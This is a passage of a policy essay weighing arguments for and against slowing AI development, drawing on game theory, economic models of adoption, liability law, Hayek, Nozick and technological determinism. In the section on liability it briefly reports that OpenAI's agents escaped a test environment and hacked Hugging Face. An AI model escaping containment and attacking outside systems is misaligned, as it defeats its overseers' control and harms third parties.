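where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Suppose that a is 5, b is 0 and d is 2. If defecting alone pays 6, the company does better by defecting whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If defecting alone pays only 3, the company should cooperate whenever it thinks its rival more likely than not to do the same. This is a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each needs confidence in the others.

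A fine for carelessness could turn the first game into the second by lowering c from 6 to 3. A company might therefore sensibly vote for a rule that it would not follow alone. Cooperation also becomes easier if companies trust each other more, gain more from joint success, lose less when a rival betrays them, or expect worse from a general race. Trust grows when companies are open about their safety work, and proof of a rival's precautions gives a company less reason to cut corners. The finding that information is dangerous applies to news of a rival's strength, which encourages a company to take fewer precautions.

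A company that pauses alone also lets its competitors free-ride, since they keep selling and later benefit from whatever it learned about safety. After the pause letter of 2023, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that good intentions would not be enough and that any rules would need enforcement.

### Waiting in order to learn

A society that does not know how dangerous a technology is can learn more by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, so they keep doing damage. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one lies ahead.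 In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and such a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster in the near future, times the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, times the lost output and damage that would follow. As the danger recedes, more sectors should switch, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In an example where damages are between one and five times a sector's output and half of the sectors cannot switch back, the technology should take about 40 years to reach the whole economy if it raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

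A better technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness, and a short delay gives up little when the benefits will continue for decades. This result depends on the damages being large compared with what the technology produces. If they are small, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

Companies in the model do the same calculation but count only the damage to themselves, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might adopt the technology first when it should be among the last. A tax equal to the expected damage that companies ignore would solve both problems if regulators could set it separately for each sector. If they cannot, it still helps to bar the most dangerous sectors from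 using the technology until the risk is lower.

The periods of 40 and 60 years illustrate the logic and should not guide policy directly, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The model is also about the use of AI across the economy, so it supports keeping AI out of, say, power grids for longer, but supports a pause in training only indirectly. It also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology. If they learn mostly from use, they will learn less while they wait.

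In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than it does. The company also suffers less than society if the technology turns out badly, or gains more if it turns out well, and the regulator does not know by how much. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

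The proof relies on an asymmetry much like the one between a company's approvals and its refusals. A company that is bolder than society will stay below the cap only if it has a reason to, such as the chance of bad news, and society then benefits from its caution too. If the company wants to exceed the cap, it may have favorable private information or just a greater appetite for risk, and the regulator cannot tell which. So the regulator can let the company go slower than the cap but not faster. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway. Setting the cap is still difficult, because the regulator has to work out the best path from what it knows. The policy with the best worst case may also do worse on average than a bolder one.

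### Automation and workers who cannot borrow

Firms can adopt a technology at an inefficient pace even if nothing goes wrong. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers whose occupation a firm automates. Their pay falls, then partly recovers as they retrain and find other jobs, which can take years. They cannot borrow much against a future salary, so an extra dollar is worth far more to them early on than later. The firm discounts future profits at the market interest rate and ignores that its investment lowers wages when workers can least afford it, so it automates too fast.

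Beraja and Zorzi show that a tax on automation, combined with help for workers who change jobs, could make displaced workers better off and leave other workers no worse off. Their argument gives no weight to equality, unlike the usual argument for taxing automation, which is that a fairer distribution is worth some loss of output.

They then fitted a fuller version of the model to the US economy, including occupational wages since 1980. Automation takes roughly 16 years to get halfway in a free market and 22 years under the best tax. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. In this version, then, slowing automation does make some people worse off, although overall welfare rises by 0.20%.

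A government that could fully compensate displaced workers would not need to slow automation for their sake. But wage supplements that helped them as much as slowing automation would cost about $20,000 per worker, and the total would far exceed what the United States budgets for such programs. It is unclear how well these numbers apply to AI, because displaced workers in the model recover by moving to occupations that firms have not automated, and there might be fewer of those if AI spread to most kinds of work at once.

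### Benefits that companies do not keep

The example of a hypothetical release left out the benefit to the model's users. Suppose having the model a year earlier is worth $30 billion to them beyond what they pay. Society's gain from immediate release is then $40 billion, twice the $20 billion of expected harm that waiting would prevent.

| | Developer | Society, without the users' benefit | Society, with the users' benefit |
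|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $10bn | $10bn | $40bn |
| Expected harm that waiting prevents | $2bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| Better choice | Release | Wait | Release |

The developer's decision is the same with or without the users' benefit, because the developer neither receives that benefit nor pays for most of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would still leave the users' benefit out of its decision. A developer that could pay the full $2 trillion would save $20 billion by waiting, so it would wait, and society would be $20 billion worse off. Charging companies the correct amount for harm can make them too cautious if nobody rewards them for the benefits they give away. Something similar may have happened with medical implants. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, although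 the fall in patents does not show how many of the lost devices would have been worth having.

The economist William Nordhaus found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century (cited in Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*). At that rate, an innovation that earned its maker $10 billion would be worth more than $300 billion to everyone else. Companies that keep so little have too weak a reason to innovate, so a market made up of them would move too slowly.

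Early figures for AI also suggest that consumers gain much more than companies earn from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users of AI tools whether they would give them up for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50, which for 115 million users comes to $172 billion a year. Companies earned about $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. The users' answers were hypothetical. Half of them would have accepted about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. Both figures exclude businesses, and the $172 billion estimate doesn't account for harm to third parties.

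The $172 billion is the value of having AI tools at all, and a slowdown would not take existing tools away. The change in that estimate over time is a better guide to what progress is worth. It rose from $116 billion to $172 billion between July 2025 and March 2026, partly because the average user valued the tools more and partly because there were more users. Nordhaus's 3% has a similar limitation, because it concerns the whole return on an innovation, most of which a delay would only postpone.

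A race can also make companies hurry too much, even if they keep only a small share of the value they create. If a company releases a model a month before a rival releases an equally good one, the public gains a month's use, but the company may gain customers for years. Companies can therefore invest too little in inventing things and too much in being first, and AI companies may be doing both.

Which error is larger depends on the product. For a writing aid or a better search tool, the uncounted benefits probably exceed the uncounted harms, and distrust of the maker's motives is a poor reason to hold it back. The argument is much stronger for a model with even a small chance of causing more harm than its developer could pay for. The proof by Koh and Sanguanmoo does not show which case is more common, because they assume that the company is at least as willing to take risks as society is.

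### Governments' motives

Governments also make decisions for people who bear much of the harm. When a government restricts exports or delays a model's release, people all over the world may wait longer for the benefits of AI, while the politicians and lobbyists behind the rule get most of the credit or influence. According to this reply, the argument from motives therefore applies to governments too, except that they will tend to slow AI down too much.

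Officials seem to have more mixed incentives than that, since they too can benefit from faster AI development through economic growth, tax revenue or a lead over a rival country. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown fits that pattern. Still, the reply is right that distrust of companies is not in itself a reason to trust officials.

People who make this reply also doubt that companies face a collective action problem. If companies wanted to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would press for limits on everyone, and for years they seemed not to. That evidence has weakened since several chief executives publicly supported a slowdown, although making a statement is much easier than campaigning for binding rules.

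People can discount a company's word without letting officials choose the pace of AI development. A government could leave the pace to developers but require them to admit independent testers, who would provide better evidence than the company's word, or to prove that they could pay for the damage they might do.

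## The case for leaving the pace to markets and courts

Some opponents of collective moderation object to a public authority choosing the speed of AI development, though they would not mind if it slowed down. They think companies should decide how fast to go, customers should reward or punish them for it, and courts should make them pay for any harm. They make four independent arguments: planners cannot know enough to set the pace well, people have a right to build things without asking permission, concentrated power is dangerous, and correcting mistakes after they happen has advantages.

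### What a planner cannot know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can make good use of knowledge that no one person has in full. Hayek wrote that every economy involves planning, and that the dispute is whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan separately. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Officials cannot collect such facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision.

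Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. That is enough to make tens of thousands of users economize, though hardly any of them know why it rose.

An official choosing a speed for AI would need a great deal of knowledge that is scattered among the people and firms who use it. A hospital knows which of its delays a better model would shorten, and a small software firm knows whether it would rather have a smarter model or a cheaper one. What they will pay affects how much developers can spend on chips. If chips become scarce, training costs more and developers drop the training runs they value least, so the market already slows AI when its inputs are more useful elsewhere. Supporters of a 10% slowdown have to explain why they prefer it to 5% or 50%, and a follower of Hayek would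 say that nobody could know enough to choose among them.

Prices reflect shortages much better than they reflect harm to strangers. A tin shortage raises the price of tin, so buyers use less without needing to understand the shortage. But no price rises when a developer trains a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the people who would lose their electricity take no part in buying or selling the model.

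Once accidents happen, lawsuits and insurance premiums can make prices reflect the harm a product does. Suppose one product causes 100 accidents a year that cost $10 million each, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Both do $1 billion of expected harm a year. The maker of the first product will soon have to fix it or charge more. The second product has a 95% chance of causing no disaster in 50 years, and until one happens its sales and insurance claims could look the same as those of a harmless product. Investors could estimate the risk in advance and pay less for the company's shares, but they would be relying on scientific judgement, as a regulator would, and they cannot lose more than the shares are worth.

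Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. Whether a model can break into a well-defended network is closer to a scientific question than to a question of local knowledge, such as which steamers have spare room for cargo. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against an agency that sets the overall rate of progress, which would have to compare the uses of AI across the whole economy, but much weaker against one that holds back models that fail a particular safety test. He was arguing against running an entire economy under one plan, and a rule about one hazard leaves nearly everything else to prices.

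Hayek also mentioned an arrangement between central planning and competition, in which organized industries do the planning. He called this monopoly and thought few people liked it when they saw it. A slowdown that the leading developers arranged among themselves would fit that description better than one that Congress enacted.

### Building without permission

Even a planner who knew the best speed for AI development might have no right to impose it. Robert Nozick gave the best-known defense of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he regarded rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, however good the purpose. A patient may choose a painful operation for the sake of better health later. Nozick argued that society cannot make the same choice, because it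 is not a single person and those who suffer may not be those who benefit. By the same reasoning, a government that stops engineers from finishing a model in order to benefit everyone else seems to be using the engineers.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, reaches a similar conclusion about technology without relying on a theory of natural rights. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he contrasts two attitudes to new inventions. The precautionary principle bars developers from proceeding until they can prove that their invention will do no harm. Permissionless innovation lets them experiment by default, and society deals with any problems that develop. "Permissionless innovation is just about freedom," Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, where he called the alternative the "mother, may I" approach.

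Regulators have a standing reason to be too strict, because the victims of a harmful product they approve will complain, while the people who would have benefited from a useful product they block may never find out. A default in favor of building corrects for this.

The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* compares the choice to a criminal trial, with permissionless innovation treating new AI as innocent until proven guilty. Courts demand strong proof before convicting because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. A wrongful conviction can send someone to prison, which delaying a training run does not do. The comparison also assumes that delaying a harmless model is worse than releasing a dangerous one, which is what the two sides disagree about.

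Nozick's chapter on risk is also less helpful to developers than his opening pages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued there that people may sometimes override another person's rights without consent if they fully compensate that person, but that they need consent first when compensation is impossible, as it is for someone who is killed.

A risky act may harm nobody, and Nozick admitted that a theory of natural rights offers no obvious way to decide how small a chance of harm is acceptable. A society could forbid the act, allow it if the actor compensates anyone who is hurt, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the danger. Compensating everyone exposed might be fairest, but Nozick thought it would be enormously cumbersome, and for a frontier model it could mean paying most people alive. Compensating only those who are hurt fails if the firm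 is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. Nozick raised this problem too, asking how anyone could be free to impose risks of harm that they could not afford to compensate.

He concluded that people may forbid some dangerous acts, but must compensate those they seriously disadvantage by doing so. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anybody. If the neighbors ban that person from driving to protect themselves, they should help pay for taxis. But they owe nothing to a manufacturer if they forbid an efficient process that might poison the neighborhood, because using dangerous processes is not a normal part of most people's lives and the manufacturer has other ways to make money.

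A company told not to train its next model is much more like the manufacturer than the driver. Very few people train frontier models, and the company could keep selling the models it has. Nozick added that someone who lost their only way of earning a living might deserve compensation. A long pause could raise that question for a developer whose computing contracts assume rapid growth, but a pause of a few weeks would not.

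Other libertarians may reject this part of Nozick's theory. The encyclopedia calls it a surprising turn and notes that he later returned to a stricter view of property, under which payment does not excuse interference. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's defense of even a minimal state fails at every step. If Warren is right, a law on the pace of AI is open to the same objection as any other law. Even someone who accepts that would probably agree with Nozick that people may stop a stranger from playing Russian roulette on them without compensating the stranger. The disagreement is then again about how dangerous frontier AI is.

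### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known popular statement of the case against a slowdown is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. According to Jones (2023), it praises free markets over centralized systems and looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more across several planets. Andreessen's investment firm reposted a conversation about it on January 1, 2026 (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026).

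Andreessen's manifesto goes well beyond defending markets in its passage on AI. He writes, as quoted by TechRadar, that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls those deaths "a form of murder", a phrase 404 Media used in its headline. He also writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. This is a version of Nordhaus's result, though the website AI for Less Suffering complains that the manifesto gives no citation.

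Meyer (2023) argues that Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is both political and utopian, despite his denials. The manifesto's use of the word "murder" for deaths that AI could have prevented causes a more specific problem. On Nozick's view rights are negative, so they forbid killing people but do not require anyone to invent a cure for them. A developer that abandons a medical model out of boredom has murdered nobody, and it is hard to see why delaying one for safety would be worse. Andreessen is instead counting lives, which is a good way to argue about policy. But anyone who counts the lives that faster AI would save must also count the deaths it might cause, and the total could favor a slowdown. By calling delay murder, Andreessen therefore gives up the protection that a theory of rights would have offered developers.

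### Many firms or one authority

An agency that decides who may train a model could use that power to help its friends, punish its critics or build powerful systems for itself. It might also make a mistake that binds everyone. When many companies compete, one company's error leaves the others free to do better, and a customer who dislikes one model can switch to another. If one company's AI turned out to be hostile, the others would have AI of similar strength to resist it.

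In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, said in a post that events were supporting this picture (reproduced in *David Sacks on the current state of AI*, 2025). He observed that the top models scored about the same on benchmarks, kept overtaking each other and were becoming more specialized, whereas people who feared catastrophe had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He took comfort from competition among five major American companies. Fortune (2025) said it was unclear which five he meant and named eight companies working on advanced AI.

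Most people who use frontier AI depend on the decisions of a few chief executives, and when subscribers wanted to sue over an alleged slowdown of the whole frontier, they named only four companies. A few companies are better than one, but they are much further from Hayek's many separate planners than the argument suggests. Sacks's evidence of close competition in August 2025 shows that no company had pulled away by then, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over most of the work of improving AI.

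When more companies have a dangerous capability, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, but an accident also becomes more likely. Suppose that each company whose model has this capability has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With five such companies, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9% a year, and with 20 it is 18%. Nozick noticed the same difficulty, that a set of acts can be intolerable together even if each would be acceptable alone.

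Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column replying to Mark Zuckerberg's ideas about powerful AI, compares such AI to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. In the series, one family rules the world while it alone controls the dragons, but the balance of power collapses when the family splits and both sides have them. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The comparison is not evidence, but it illustrates how the argument for dispersing power assumes that defending is easier than attacking. If attacking is easier, equally strong rivals each have a reason to strike early instead of keeping the peace. Nobody knows yet whether powerful AI will make attacking or defending easier.

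The fear of a single authority is still a good reason to limit a regulator's power. A statute with published thresholds that apply to every company gives officials much less discretion than a power to approve each model as they see fit. It would also help smaller developers, because the largest companies can most easily survive a slow, expensive approval process, which could leave the field with fewer firms.

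### Slowing down alone and paying for harm

Sacks, who by September 2026 chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the chief executives' call for a slowdown by telling them to go ahead. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he objected to the requests that came with the call, saying the companies did not need anyone's permission or an antitrust exemption, which would let them form a cartel. He also saw no need for an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products.

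Sacks also denied that the motive was purely altruistic. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial that agrees with him, quotes him at length. He says a developer faces "massive product-liability exposure" if its model enables a serious cyberattack. Customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Sacks thought it was good business to give up some power for reliability. If he is right, being careful is also in a developer's own interest, so nobody has to settle whether AI executives are sincere.

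Liability has an advantage over an approval process that Hayek's argument helps to explain. A regulator has to work out which precautions are worthwhile, while a court only has to decide what happened and who should pay. The prospect of paying gives the developer, which knows its own models best, a reason to look for the cheapest effective precaution. Courts also rule on harm that has occurred rather than on predicted harm.

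OpenAI's behavior gives Sacks some support. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the company paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack. But OpenAI was responding to an embarrassing fault that was already known. Buyers punish a model that does things they didn't ask for, but they have much less reason to punish one that does exactly what they ask, even when the buyer is a criminal using it to break into a bank.

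The word "agree" in Sacks's advice also matters, because an agreement to slow down may break the antitrust law he wants to keep. The subscribers' suit described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), which alleges such an agreement, came within a week of his post. That leaves each company to slow down alone, which suits a company worried about its own product much better than one worried about the race.

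Europe will soon partly test the liability half of the proposal. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Victims will have to show that a defect in the software caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. The test is only partial because the EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs.

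Even good liability law works only if someone sues. Nozick pointed out that nobody would go to court over a loss of 20 cents, even if every American had suffered one, and suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the general public. Class actions do something similar. Proving who caused the harm is a harder problem. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the court has to divide the blame among the criminal, the developer and perhaps the hospital, if it neglected its security. Developers can't know in advance how much of the blame they will bear.

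Irreversible harm is the more basic difficulty. Damages are meant to put victims back where they were, and no payment can do that for the dead. The threat of damages can still deter a firm, but only weakly if the firm couldn't pay them. Liability also works only if the courts and the people who need them survive the harm. These problems matter little when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but they remove most of the reason to rely on liability alone for the loss of control that Amodei and others fear.

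In August Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That shows that approval and profit can coexist, though it leaves out the industries that never got started. The DMV is a better model than Sacks intended, because licensing drivers doesn't replace holding them liable. Drivers need a license before they take a car out, but they can still be sued after a crash, and most states require them to carry insurance so that there is money to pay damages.

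### When the presumption gives way

The case still supports a presumption against prior restraint. People should be free to build and sell AI without permission unless there is good evidence that a kind of AI poses a large and irreversible risk to people outside the transaction. Most AI products would never meet that condition, so customers and courts could deal with any problems they cause.

This is close to what Thierer already believes. He would allow precautions where a technology could have "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences", according to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, which gives the example of drones flying just above airport runways. In an interview with Jared Meyer, he mentioned new drugs as another possible exception. So the most prominent advocate of permissionless innovation and a moderate supporter of a slowdown agree on the form of the rule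 and disagree mainly about whether frontier AI is an exception.

Much of that disagreement is about the word "immediate". The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer as wanting experiments to proceed unless there is "a concrete, near-term threat". This is sensible when warning signs come early, because society can then learn more before it acts, but less sensible when the technology moves faster than the legislature. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete alone grows eightfold a year, and a law takes two years to pass after the first clear warning, AI will be completing tasks 64 times as long by the time the law passes. A better test would be whether there will still be time to act once the danger is plain.

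The presumption also needs a rule about access to evidence. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene, but the companies hold most of the evidence. A regulator that must show a model is dangerous before examining it will never be able to do so. Anyone who doesn't want the presumption to become a permanent exemption should therefore accept that companies have some duty to disclose test results or admit outside evaluators. Sacks might resist even that, since he has questioned the independence of METR, one of the main evaluators, but his doubts about METR are a reason to find other evaluators.

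A general 10% slowdown would have trouble meeting this standard, because it would hold back harmless work along with dangerous work. A law requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before they release a model able to cripple a power grid would meet it far more easily. But frontier models are general-purpose, so the model that can find a flaw in the grid's software may be the same one that a hospital is waiting for.

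## The claim that the pace cannot be chosen

Most people who argue about slowing AI assume that a society could do it. Technological determinists doubt this, because they think human choices can do little to change the course of technology.

The best-known recent version is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Its writers founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it, because every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. Once an invention is possible and offers a large advantage, somebody will make it. With AI, they expect machines that replace workers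 to beat tools that help them, because a tool still needs a person to use it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

Mechanize will find it easier to hire if engineers believe the pace cannot be chosen, so its founders' confidence is weak evidence. Their historical examples are better evidence, because anyone can check them. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for almost the same telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining.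 Whole societies have converged too. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

### Four things that might be fixed

People who call a technology inevitable may mean any of four things, and each would rule out a different kind of policy.

| What is supposedly fixed | What this would rule out |
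|---|---|
| The technology will come eventually | A permanent ban |
| The order in which technologies come | Building safeguards before the dangers they address |
| The date | Slowing down, pausing or speeding up |
| How people use the technology | Rules about its uses and who benefits from them |

The claim that society cannot slow AI requires its arrival date to be fixed, or so nearly fixed that no law could move it by a useful amount. A more modest argument is that the date can move but moving it is pointless, because the same things would happen a few years later. This requires the order of developments and the uses of AI to be fixed. The claim that AI will come eventually is easier to defend than claims that its date, order or uses are fixed, but it does little to support either argument. The date of an inevitable event can still matter, as most people think the date of their death does.

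According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not stop. The conjecture gives no date, so it is compatible with a delay of a thousand years. Development would stop if humanity went extinct, which is one of the four families of future scenarios Bostrom lists in *The Future of Humanity*. Someone who thinks that hurried AI could kill everyone can therefore accept the conjecture and still want a slowdown, partly so that the remaining technology gets developed.

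The order of inventions is partly fixed. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote a doctoral thesis on technological determinism, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power. But he thinks someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. If AI safety research is like the seat belt, it can advance before capabilities do, and delaying capabilities is useful. If researchers can learn to control a powerful model only by building one, a delay helps much less. Each is probably true of some safety problems.

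The use of a technology is the least fixed of the four. Several countries have built nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since 1945. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, makes a similar point about the end of the British Empire. Britain was always going to lose control of America, Canada and India, but America fought a war for independence, Canada separated slowly and peacefully, and in India hundreds of thousands of people died. Those differences still affect the three countries. A society with more time before full automation could likewise reach it with better laws and fewer casualties, though extra time guarantees neither.

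### How far the date can move

Barnett and colleagues treat the pace of automation as a choice and recommend going faster, although people cite their essay to show that the pace cannot be chosen. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable" and that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They then argue that delay would be a mistake, because automation would bring abundance and medical cures. They would not need that argument if nobody could delay automation.

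This also answers one of the charges in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Drago cofounded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, so he has a commercial interest opposed to Mechanize's. His title refers to John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whether to save or damn them, but who preached to convert them anyway. Drago thinks Mechanize is just as inconsistent when it recruits engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable. But Mechanize can consistently believe that automation is inevitable and that more engineers would bring it sooner. If it does hasten automation, though, it is responsible for whatever good or harm results from having it earlier.

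Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett himself put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Mechanize expects welfare programs, investments and charity to support people who can't live on their wages. Perhaps they will, but governments would need time to prepare, which is an argument about the right pace of AI development.

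The examples of simultaneous invention are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. Likewise, an AI company that stops alone may delay the field very little. But Bell and Gray worked under the same patent law, which offered a successful inventor exclusive rights, and a different law would have affected both. Simultaneous discoveries suggest that inventors respond to shared conditions, which can include laws. The examples therefore give much less reason to doubt that a rule for every developer would slow AI than to doubt that a pause by one company would.

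The evidence from simultaneous inventions also has a selection problem, because historians can count inventions that two people made at once more easily than those that nobody made for centuries after they became possible. Drago offers some candidates for the second group. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. Some historians explain this by a lack of draft animals, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows. In the second century BC the Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the sky, and he says nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects such cases from premodern societies, argues that they should persuade people that the tech tree has more viable branches than they would assume. It takes seriously the objection that the modern world is different, and that objection has some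 force. Researchers now read each other's work within days, and dozens of firms may look for the same improvement, so gaps of centuries are unlikely, though gaps of five or ten years are more plausible.

Dafoe makes a more careful argument that the date of a breakthrough is roughly fixed. The main ideas behind neural networks came long before they were useful, because computing was too expensive. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, someone was bound to find out what the ideas could do. Each breakthrough therefore has a window. It can't happen before the window opens, and it is unlikely to stay undiscovered after the window closes. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022 and released it in 2023.

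But Nvidia's revenue reflects how much people chose to spend on chips, so in this example the window depends on spending. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates three factors in the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, hardware improvements multiply it by about 1.5, larger investments in hardware by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms by 3. Together these multiply it by about 11, so it grows a thousandfold in just under three years. If a tax or a law held investment at its present level, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take about four years and seven months.

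That is a delay of more than a year and a half, even with no limit on chip design or algorithms. Genewein and colleagues stress that all these rates are uncertain. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, or shorter if AI takes over more of the research.

Determinists can also point out that systems recover from interference. Dafoe notes that Germany and Japan had returned to their prewar growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. A one-year pause in training could delay AI by much less than a year if chipmakers kept producing and researchers kept having ideas, since developers would restart with better tools. This is a good objection to short pauses that restrict only one input. It is also a reason to judge a proposal by how much it would delay AI rather than by how long it would last.

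### If incentives decide, laws can too

Drago objects that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues say that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming advantages. They don't count nuclear power as a counterexample because other fuels can replace it, or human cloning because its advantages would take decades to appear. If they judged a technology's advantages by whether people had adopted it, no counterexample would be possible. They could avoid this problem by naming in advance which technologies have such advantages, but they have named only AI, which is the case in dispute.

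A more basic reply accepts that incentives determine what people build, but points out that laws help determine incentives, as liability rules, subsidies and export controls already do for AI. Suppose a developer expects to earn $12 billion from a training run that costs $10 billion. If a new law requires $3 billion of testing first, the run would lose money, and a developer that follows its incentives will cancel or postpone it. The more strictly developers follow incentives, the better such a law works. There would be more reason to doubt that laws could slow powerful AI if engineers would build it out of curiosity, even at a financial loss.

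Drago's example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments subsidized them until large-scale production made them cheap. The subsidies made wind and solar profitable, so companies built them. An incentive determinist who looked only at early prices would have predicted the wrong outcome.

### Competition between states

Determinists answer that governments follow incentives too. They argue that a state that slows a powerful technology becomes poorer and weaker than one that does not, and eventually either changes its policy or loses the power to set its own. Barnett and colleagues make the point briefly, saying that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. Dafoe has developed the idea into a theory.

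Dafoe starts from a disagreement among scholars. Those who study particular inventions closely find people arguing, guessing and choosing, and conclude that technology could have developed in many ways. Those who study centuries of data find trends that nobody seems able to change. Dafoe thinks both are right about what they study. People can live however they like for a while, but their way of living needs resources and has to survive economic competition and occasional war. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, quotes a harsher version from MacInnes and colleagues, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

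Dafoe's main case is Japan, which could choose to do without guns only until a stronger country decided to interfere. By his account, its Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. The policy lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had become an industrial power.

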